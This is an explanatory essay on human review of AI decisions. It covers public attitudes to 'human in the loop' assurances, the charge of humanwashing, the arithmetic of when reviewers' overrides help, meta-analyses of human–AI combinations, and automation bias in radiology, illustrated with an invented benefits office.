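Most patients whose Medicare Advantage insurer refuses care never appeal, so they never deal with the person who would reconsider their case. Knowing that such a person exists might still change how they feel about the refusal. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions seems to rely on this when it answers questions about its fraud model by saying that people make the final decision.

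Researchers measure several attitudes that people often call trust. A claimant at the invented benefits office trusts its system if she is willing to rely on it even though it could harm her. She finds the system fair if she thinks it treats people properly, and legitimate if she accepts the office's right to decide even when it refuses her claim. Willingness to use a system matters more where people have a choice. A patient may be able to pick a hospital that doesn't use AI, but the claimant has no other benefits office to go to.

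These attitudes can diverge. The claimant might believe the software makes fewer mistakes than any caseworker and still think it unfair that nobody heard about her brother's loan.

### What people tell pollsters

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports on a survey of 3,513 UK residents, carried out with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. The researchers invited people at random from a standing panel, and 62% took part. The survey asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with the use of AI, and respondents could choose several answers. Laws and regulations were the most common choice, at 72%, and procedures for appealing against AI decisions came second, at 65%. Information about how a system had reached its decision was chosen by 61%.

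The question measured comfort rather than trust, and respondents had to predict how they would react to a procedure that most had probably never used. An appeal procedure also doesn't have to involve a human. In the same survey, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, but only 37% said that humans rather than computers should make such decisions. So at least a quarter of respondents were uncomfortable with automated decisions but did not insist on human ones.

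For benefits decisions, 60% of respondents were concerned that people would rely too much on the technology at the expense of professional judgement. Many people already seem to suspect that staff would defer to the software, so hearing that staff are involved may not reassure them. But only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, so most were judging something new to them.

Several American surveys from 2026 covered decisions made by AI, humans or both. They include Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll by YouGov (2026), and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports on another, by researchers at Johns Hopkins University.

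| Source | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, random telephone sample | Whom to rely on for reading medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than a human | 81% AI and a human together, 14% a human only, 3% AI only |
| YouGov | 1,099 adult citizens | Trust in AI to make ethical or unbiased decisions | 23% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust for ethical decisions, 32% for unbiased ones |
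| The Independent | 2,122 adults | A legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits | More than 73% in favour |
| Rutgers | 5,154 adults, online, not a random sample | The role of AI in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and medical priority | Under 10% would let AI make the final call unsupervised, and 45% to 54% would not use it at all |

Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac, attributes the scan result to a lack of trust in AI. But respondents could reasonably have thought that two readers would catch more than one, because the question supposed only that the AI was more accurate than a human, not more accurate than the two working together. The result therefore may not show that people prefer human review even where it makes decisions worse.

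In the Rutgers survey, fewer than 10% of respondents would let AI make hiring decisions unsupervised, but 34% would let it assist if it didn't make the final decision. For parole, 26% would accept AI in that assisting role. Giving a human the final say might therefore increase acceptance substantially, but about half of the respondents rejected any use of AI in these decisions, so a human reviewer wouldn't change their minds.

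### Does a reviewer make a decision seem fairer?

These polls cannot show whether adding a reviewer changes anyone's mind. Researchers can test this by writing a short invented scenario, called a vignette, and mentioning a reviewer in only some copies.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) described a fictional loan approval process to 267 people. They varied whether the loan was for a holiday or a home, and whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. They measured informational fairness, which concerns what the applicant learns about the decision, and procedural fairness, which concerns how the lender reaches it.

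Explanations improved informational fairness, and the right to contest improved procedural fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either kind of fairness, or that it mattered whether the applicant wanted a holiday or a home.

An experiment with 267 people can't rule out a modest effect of human oversight. If half of them read about oversight and half didn't, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and it could easily have missed a smaller one. The right to contest did have a detectable effect in the same sample. This hints that it matters more than oversight, but detecting one effect and not the other doesn't prove that the two differ.

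Human oversight may also have opposing effects. In an exploratory analysis, Yurrita and colleagues found that oversight may have made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias. An applicant might be glad that a person can catch a mistake but worry that another reviewer would have decided differently.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) summarises other experiments, which have produced mixed results. In the 2023 loan scenario, the human supervised only cases where the AI had low confidence, so some participants may have assumed that nobody would look at theirs. But Wang and colleagues described a human who supervised every decision, and they found no significant difference either.

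Nagtegaal studied how public employees see decisions that managers make about them, and tested an arrangement in which a human decided after considering the software's advice. For simple tasks, this could make the process seem fairer. For complex tasks, the advantage appeared only when the same people judged more than one arrangement. A real claimant sees only one, so experiments that show each person a single arrangement are probably a better guide to how claimants react.

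In a 2025 experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 223 people about a city that used either software alone or software with a human to look for illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated the human and the software together as more able and more benevolent than the software alone. Whether the software followed written rules or calculated probabilities made no clear difference.

The researchers concluded that adding a human may make the process seem fairer indirectly, because people think the decision-maker is more competent and has more integrity. This is weaker evidence than a direct effect would be, because the researchers randomly assigned who read about a human but couldn't assign who thought the decision-maker was competent. For example, someone who generally likes the city government may rate it highly on both competence and fairness.

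Researchers have studied appeals less. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues tested several appeal designs and found that none improved perceived fairness. Lyons and colleagues compared different kinds of appeal with each other, which can show which kind people prefer but not whether having an appeal helps. The loan experiment is therefore one of the few to find a benefit from the right to contest. Even in that experiment, participants who read about an appeal could still rate the process poorly on how far it let the applicant speak and influence the outcome.

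The kind of decision also matters. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2018 American experiment by Lee. Participants considered algorithms about as fair as humans at assigning work and making schedules, but less fair at hiring and evaluating workers.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found a similar gap between human and AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and made decisions that were easier to interpret. The procedure might therefore provide some of what people want from a human judge. But both experiments compared a human with a machine, so they don't show what happens when a human reviews the machine's work.

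### Trust and willingness to use

Naomi Aoki, a public policy scholar, ran an online experiment with Japanese respondents to test how an assurance that humans remained involved in decisions affected trust. Her conclusion is clear from her paper's title, as given in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, which refers to the "importance" of that assurance for public trust in AI. Deployers typically offer the public an assurance too, so the experiment resembles real life in that respect.

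*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) measured people's willingness to use an imperfect algorithm. Participants were paid to make accurate forecasts and could choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Being allowed to make larger adjustments made little difference.

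These participants controlled the algorithm themselves, so the experiment is a better guide to how caseworkers would react to the software than to how claimants would. But it suggests that a little control can make people much more willing to use a system. A manager who wanted staff to accept new software could give them an override that rarely changes a decision.

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, concludes that there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI. This is compatible with the weak results on fairness. A patient might agree to let a hospital use AI because a doctor will be involved, and still think a particular decision about her treatment was unfair.

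### Is the trust warranted?

Trust is warranted if it rises and falls with how well the system works. Yurrita and colleagues did not vary how many mistakes the human reviewer caught in either of their experiments, so participants had to rely on their own assumptions. Any who rated the reviewer favourably may have been imagining a good one.

According to In-Mind, people expect a human to prevent bad outcomes, consider individual circumstances, explain the decision and take responsibility if something goes wrong. They also think a human is easier to persuade. Each of these assumptions is a reasonable ground for trust if it is true. But a doctor who can't interpret the software can't explain its diagnosis, and persuading a doctor doesn't help if they have no authority to change it.

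The human may also make the process feel familiar. In-Mind compares this to the picture of a credit card that a phone shows during a payment. The picture makes a new technology look like an old one, but it doesn't help process the payment.

Confidence in AI can also change for reasons that seem to have little to do with how well it works. According to Rutgers, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed. Both groups lived with much the same technology, so politics probably explains more of the reversal than performance does. The question was about AI in general, though, and people might judge a particular benefits system more carefully.

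Unwarranted trust can harm people by discouraging appeals. Suppose the invented benefits office approves every flag without checking it, so that 495 honest people lose their payments. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, about 40 people get their money back. If a caseworker's signature persuades half of those who would have appealed that the decision must be right, only about 20 people get their money back. Nobody has shown that signatures have this effect, but it is plausible when people are told that someone has checked the decision.

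### The charge of humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accuse people who promote and write about AI of encouraging this kind of trust. They take the word from greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. Humanwashing means mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe while leaving out uncomfortable facts about what the human does.

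Wilson and colleagues object especially to the word "loop". When an operator controls a robot remotely, sensors send her information and she sends instructions back. She is part of a loop because the robot's next action depends on her. But someone who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" only wants information and doesn't normally expect to act. They argue that the word blurs this difference. A reader may think that a reviewer controls the system when she only sees its outputs.

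Organisations also have a legal reason to use the phrase, because a decision that involves a human may fall outside the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. Wilson and colleagues also draw on the work of Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms and argues that oversight policies can legitimise flawed systems. They advise readers to ask what effect the human is supposed to have on a decision, and whether there is any evidence that the human has that effect.

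DWP's statement about the final decision fails this test because it doesn't describe any effect of human review. But the department has also published how many high-risk requests its staff rejected, so it would be unfair to dismiss everything it says about them as humanwashing. Those figures show that staff sometimes refuse payment, but not how often they are right to do so.

*Humanwashing* makes an argument about language and doesn't measure how many people the phrase misleads. The British survey suggests a good part of the public is already wary of staff who rely too much on technology. The charge is therefore more convincing as a criticism of what organisations publish than as a description of what the public believes.

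### The value of being heard

A defender of human review can reply that people want more from it than error correction. Psychologists who study procedural fairness also ask whether people can state their case, whether the process treats everybody consistently and without bias, and whether someone can correct a mistake. On this view, a claimant who gets to explain her brother's loan to a caseworker has a good reason to think better of the office even if its reviewers rarely change a decision, because her trust isn't based on the error rate.

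This is a good argument for a real conversation with the claimant, but it doesn't justify having a caseworker merely sign off on the decision. If the caseworker had already pressed the refusal button before they spoke, the claimant is mistaken about the thing she values.

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that people affected by automated decisions wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and a proper allocation of responsibility. An office could provide the first two through an adviser who has no power over the outcome, as long as it was honest about the adviser's role, but someone else would need to take responsibility.

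Making people feel heard also carries a risk. Someone who thinks a process was fair may accept a refusal more readily, which spares her a pointless dispute if the refusal is correct. But a sympathetic conversation could also leave her less likely to challenge a refusal that is wrong.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether trust depends on how well a reviewer corrects mistakes, researchers would need to vary both whether there is a reviewer and her catch rate, the share of the software's mistakes she corrects. They could give each participant one of five descriptions of a benefits office.

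| What the participant reads | Honest people refused each month |
|---|---|
| Software decides alone | 450 |
| Software wrongly flags 500 people and a reviewer catches 10% of the mistakes | 450 |
| Better software decides alone | 50 |
| Software wrongly flags 500 people and a reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes | 50 |
| Software wrongly flags 500 people and a reviewer checks every flag, with no catch rate given | Not stated |

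All the descriptions should say that the office stops the same amount of fraud. Otherwise participants might suspect that the reviewer with the 90% catch rate clears almost everybody, including dishonest claimants.

If participants trusted the reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes no more than the one who catches 10%, they would be reassured by a reviewer's presence rather than her work. If they trusted the more accurate reviewer much more, they would at least be responding to evidence. Comparing a reviewer with software that refuses the same number of honest people would show whether people value a human for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to talk to.

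The description without a catch rate is closest to what most organisations tell the public. If people trusted an office described that way as much as one whose reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, an office with poor reviewers would gain by not disclosing their catch rate. That would be a strong argument for requiring deployers to publish a catch rate from an independent audit.

With about 400 people per description, or 2,000 in all, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups. They should ask about trust, fairness and legitimacy separately. People may say they want a human reviewer but be unwilling to pay 50 pence for one, so the researchers could also give participants a small payment that depends on the system's decision and let them spend part of it to switch to another arrangement.

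Even then, participants would be reading about an imaginary office, and none of them would depend on the money. A real benefits office could test the same thing in its refusal letters. Every letter would describe the review accurately, but only some, chosen at random, would include the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch. If that share was low, claimants who saw it would probably trust the office less, and more of those wrongly refused might appeal.

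## Do people and machines together decide better than either alone?

If a benefits office publishes only the share of software errors that its reviewers catch, claimants can't tell whether the reviewers reduce mistakes overall. Reviewers also overturn decisions that the software got right. If they do this more often than they correct its errors, the office would make fewer mistakes without them.

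### How good do overrides have to be?

Let a be the system's accuracy on the cases the reviewer sees, h the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. For yes-or-no decisions, the final accuracy is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h. The reviewer adds (1 − a)h and subtracts af, so she improves on the system only if h/f exceeds a/(1 − a). *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the same accounting for any arrangement that passes some cases from an AI to a person.

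Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer corrects 40 of its 100 errors. If she also wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, she introduces 18 new errors, leaving 922 correct decisions. If she wrongly overrides 5%, she introduces 45, leaving 895, which is fewer than the system gets right without a reviewer.

The office then buys better software, which gets 980 cases right. The reviewer still corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs. With only 20 errors to find, she now corrects 8 and spoils about 20 correct outputs.

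| System's accuracy | Share of correct outputs she overrides | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Correct decisions after review | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 40 | 18 | 922 | 69% |
| 90% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 895 | 47% |
| 98% | 2% | 8 | 20 | 968 | 29% |

The reviewer improved the old system's decisions, but the same work makes the new system's decisions worse. To avoid this, she could wrongly override at most about 0.8% of the new system's correct outputs.

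The last column gives a simpler version of the same test. Review raises accuracy if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. An auditor could check this by re-examining only the overrides, without estimating how many errors the reviewer missed.

The relevant value of a is the system's accuracy on the cases that reach the reviewer. The invented benefits office's software classifies 95% of all claims correctly, but only 15% of its flags are right, and caseworkers open only the flagged files. For those files a/(1 − a) is about 0.18, so almost any review will reduce errors. Staff who cleared half of the flags at random would clear about 248 honest claimants and 45 fraudulent ones. If the same staff checked all 10,000 claims, a/(1 − a) would be 19, and they would need to be very careful about overriding the software.

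Human review can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy, if one kind of error is worse than another. Suppose that all 1,000 of the software's outputs were refusals in the case of the reviewer who reduced the number of correct decisions from 900 to 895. She then paid 40 people who were entitled to the money and 45 who weren't. If wrongly refusing someone is three times as bad as wrongly paying someone, her corrections outweigh her mistakes by 120 to 45, so the benefits office should keep her as a reviewer.

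A reviewer can raise accuracy and still do more harm than good if the mistakes she introduces are worse than the ones she removes. Suppose software recommends a biopsy for 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. A doctor cancels 40 needless biopsies and 18 necessary ones, raising the number of correct decisions to 922. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, her 18 mistakes do more than four times as much harm as her 40 corrections prevent. In general, if a mistake the reviewer introduces is k times as bad as one she removes, h/f has to exceed ka/(1 − a) for her review to do more good than harm.

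### Better than whom?

Researchers compare people working with AI against two baselines. They call it augmentation when a person with the AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the two together do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. An office considering software for its caseworkers needs to know about augmentation. An office that already has software and is deciding whether to pay for reviewers needs to compare the reviewed decisions with the software's own.

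Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that when an AI is more accurate than a person, the person can easily decide better with it than alone by following its advice. They add that this leaves open why the person should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

Much of the medical evidence addresses only augmentation, meaning whether people do better with AI than without it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies of clinicians reading scans. Without AI, they detected 66% of cancers and correctly cleared 82% of healthy patients. With AI, they detected 79% and cleared 87%, although the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. If the improvement is real, clinicians using AI would find 13 more cancers and raise 45 fewer false alarms in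 a group of 1,000 patients of whom 100 had cancer. The comparison leaves out the AI's results on its own, so a hospital can't tell from it whether the clinicians caught the software's mistakes or added some of their own.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 separate results. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive g means that the combination did better than the baseline.

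| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
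| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The average augmentation was substantial. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But there was no synergy on average. Judging only by the measured scores, it would have been better to let the stronger of the two, the person or the AI, do the task alone.

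The finding for creative tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant. Human review of automated decisions is a decision task, and on those tasks people and machines together did worse.

One of the experiments shows how much the result depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Its tasks used the same participant pool and interface, and the AI was equally accurate at each.

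| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people made the AI's answers worse, because they spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. A researcher who hadn't tested the AI alone would have missed this and reported that the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points. With the birds, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and the final accuracy was 17 points higher than its own, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

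Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who is better than the AI can match the baseline by ignoring the AI and improve on it by accepting good advice, while someone who is worse has to give up her own judgement almost every time just to match it.

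A caseworker who has the claimant's bank statements and time to read them may be like the participants who knew birds well, but one who has three minutes and the same few facts as the software is probably closer to those who guessed at hotel reviews.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy. This casts some doubt on laws that require deployers to help reviewers interpret outputs. But it doesn't show that explanations are useless, because the experiments used many kinds, and good ones may have helped while others misled people.

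These averages are a poor guide to any particular office. Nearly 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflected real differences between experiments, not sampling error. The participants included doctors, students and people doing small paid tasks online, and researchers may have chosen tasks that differ from those in real workplaces. Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline also sets it slightly too high, because the better score will sometimes be partly due to luck. Most experiments measured average accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a human may still be worth including in radiology or bail decisions if she prevents rare but very harmful errors.

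They found signs that journals had favoured positive results about augmentation, but not about synergy, so the augmentation estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

### Newer experiments

The search ended in June 2023, so the review covers mostly older kinds of AI. Results may already have been improving, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

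The same three researchers have since reviewed experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for studies, read them, extract the figures and repeat the process as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

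The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments narrowed this second gap to −0.20. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that people and AI are getting worse at working together, because the tasks differ and the confidence intervals overlap.

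Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison with the AI alone. Most researchers still measure whether AI helps people and don't check whether people help the AI.

An automated review can make mistakes. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from a different company agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about full papers. It found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked. The review also excludes work that has not yet passed peer review, so many of the AI systems in it are probably older than those an office could buy today.

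Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having both judge the same question. In a benefits office, for example, the software might compare declared earnings with tax records while a caseworker asks the claimant about any mismatch. The 2024 review found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to draw any conclusion. In the newer review, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation and more synergy. Experiments with explanations also showed more augmentation this time. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments separately and didn't correct for the number of tests, so they treat these results as ideas for future experiments.

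### Would people do better with practice?

People may decide badly with an AI's help because they have had no chance to learn when it makes mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answer after each case in at least some conditions.

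Studies with this kind of feedback tended to show synergy (g = 0.12) and those without it tended to show a loss (g = −0.17), though neither clearly differed from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI also explained its output, where g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31, a clear loss, without it. An explanation can make a wrong answer look convincing, and a person who never learns the right answer can't find out which explanations to distrust.

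The evidence for this is thin. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results, and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The results still pointed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues allowed for each of the other features in the original review.

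If they are right, the 2024 average understates how well people who can learn on the job will do. But a caseworker may not learn much this way, because she is more likely to hear about a fraudster she paid than about an honest claimant she refused. Over the years, this feedback could lead her to refuse more people without becoming more accurate.

### Why two judges can beat one

A reviewer can correct an AI's errors only if she doesn't make the same ones. Suppose that an AI is right in 90% of 1,000 cases and a person in 80%, and that their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI is. The person would then be right in about 80 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong.

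| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 |

The person and the AI are both wrong in only 20 cases, so someone who always knew which one to believe would be right in 980. If the person had been wrong in every case the AI got wrong, she could have corrected none of its errors, and the best possible result would have been 900.

But independent errors only make it possible for the two to decide better together than either would alone. The person and the AI disagree in 260 cases, and the person is right in only 80 of them. If she always insists on her own view, accuracy falls to 80%, so she needs some sign of which disagreements she is likely to be right about.

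Confidence can be such a sign. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same photographs, but the people never saw the programs' answers. A statistical model combined the answers in pairs, giving more weight to the more confident one.

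The judgements of a person and a program had a correlation of about 0.4 (0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated), compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs. A person and a program could therefore do better together than two people or two programs, even if one was somewhat less accurate than the other. For the most distorted photographs, combined accuracy rose from 64% to 75% when the model included confidence and the mistakes that people and programs typically made in each category.

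The combination worked best only when the person and the program were about equally accurate, and Steyvers and colleagues calculated that combining their judgements would still have limits even if those judgements were unrelated. If one is much less accurate than the other, its judgements add more noise than information. The experiment also shows how well a good statistical rule can combine two separate judgements, not how well a person decides after seeing the AI's answer.

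Seeing the AI's answer may make people less useful as a check on it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* explains that AI advice can make people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy might not change, but they would catch fewer of the AI's errors. This is an argument for DWP's practice of hiding the score from its staff.

It may be hard to design an AI whose errors differ from people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that on two sets of prediction tasks, language models tended to err in the same direction as people. The researchers told the models to anticipate human errors, argue against the obvious answer, or rely on different information, but the models' errors became negatively correlated with people's in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task.

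### Radiologists with a better machine

A reviewer may also have information that the AI lacks. In the benefits office, this might be the claimant's explanation that her brother was repaying a loan. In radiology, it is the patient's clinical history. A persistent cough, for example, makes it more likely that a shadow on a chest X-ray is pneumonia rather than cancer.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well people combine such information with an AI's estimates. In the study, 227 professional radiologists, most of them paid to take part, diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also had the clinical history, the AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories.

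Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced specialists, who had seen both the X-ray and the clinical history. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates moved their own about 18% closer to them, but their diagnoses didn't improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' average opinion by 4%.

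On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's estimates helped when it was confident that the patient didn't have a condition, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure, and when the radiologist had already been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, but neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted who would.

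More information should never make a perfectly rational person's decisions worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists used it. They described each final judgement with this equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that the patient doesn't. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only what the AI's estimate added to her own evidence. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8.

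Giving good advice too little weight wastes some of its value but still moves the estimate in the right direction. The harm came instead from treating the AI's estimate as separate evidence, even though both estimates were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability of a rare condition at 70%, and the AI then gives 40%. Because 40% is well above the condition's usual rate, she might take it as further support and raise her estimate. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so she should probably lower hers. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised theirs on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

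A caseworker could do the same with the brother's deposits. She notices regular payments that look like wages, then sees a score of 0.97 and concludes that two pieces of evidence point to fraud. If the software based its score on those same deposits, she has counted one piece of evidence twice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mistake mathematically. Let τ₀, τH and τA be the precisions of shared prior knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence, and let λ measure how much the two sets of evidence overlap. Better decisions have a lower expected loss. This loss is 1/(τ₀ + τA) for the AI alone and 1/T + 2λτA/T² for a person who uses both sources as if they were separate, where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

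If the precisions are 1, 2 and 4, the person alone has an expected loss of 0.33 and the AI alone 0.20. Without any overlap, the person using both has a loss of 0.14, which is synergy. With λ at 0.5, her loss is 0.22, which is lower than hers alone but higher than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern on average in both of their reviews, and double counting is one of several possible causes.

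The radiologists missed an opportunity to do better than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical rule combining a radiologist's judgement with the AI's estimate would score 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap is small, but some of it comes from diagnoses that neither the radiologist nor the AI could have got right alone.

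The choice of standard could affect these results, since the specialists might share other radiologists' blind spots. The findings held under several alternative standards, but all of them relied on radiologists' opinions. The AI also dates from 2019. A radiologist would find it harder to improve on a better one, for the same reason that the office's reviewer did more harm after the office upgraded its software.

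Agarwal and colleagues found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's estimate, because the radiologists combined the evidence badly. If radiologists made better use of the estimates, many more cases should go to the two together. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a version of this division of cases that one of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has proposed for hospitals. The AI would handle cases where its confidence is high, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure.

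If a benefits office copied this arrangement, any refusal the software made with high confidence would be a solely automated decision, and in the EU the office would need an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR. The office would also have to be sure that the software's confidence was reliable, since the claimant whose brother was repaying a loan had a score of 0.97.

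## Why do reviewers miss the machine's errors?

A caseworker who sees the score of 0.97 before she reads the bank statements may trust it over the evidence in the file and refuse an honest claimant. She may also dismiss a correct score for a claimant who is hiding wages. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) calls the first tendency automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. Automation bias lowers the share of the software's errors that she corrects, and algorithm aversion raises the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides.

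### Following a wrong suggestion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers supplied a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. They made the first 10 suggestions correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

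| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were right for 70% of the test's 40 mammograms. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 62% of them correctly and a very experienced one about 71%, so most participants would have done better by copying every suggestion.

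The radiologists never read mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help they got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, adds that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. It is hard to say which way these differences affected the result, because frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, while the lack of consequences might have made them less careful.

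A reviewer can also miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also looked at those cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But it compared the same readers with and without AI, so it measures harm more directly than the BI-RADS experiment can.

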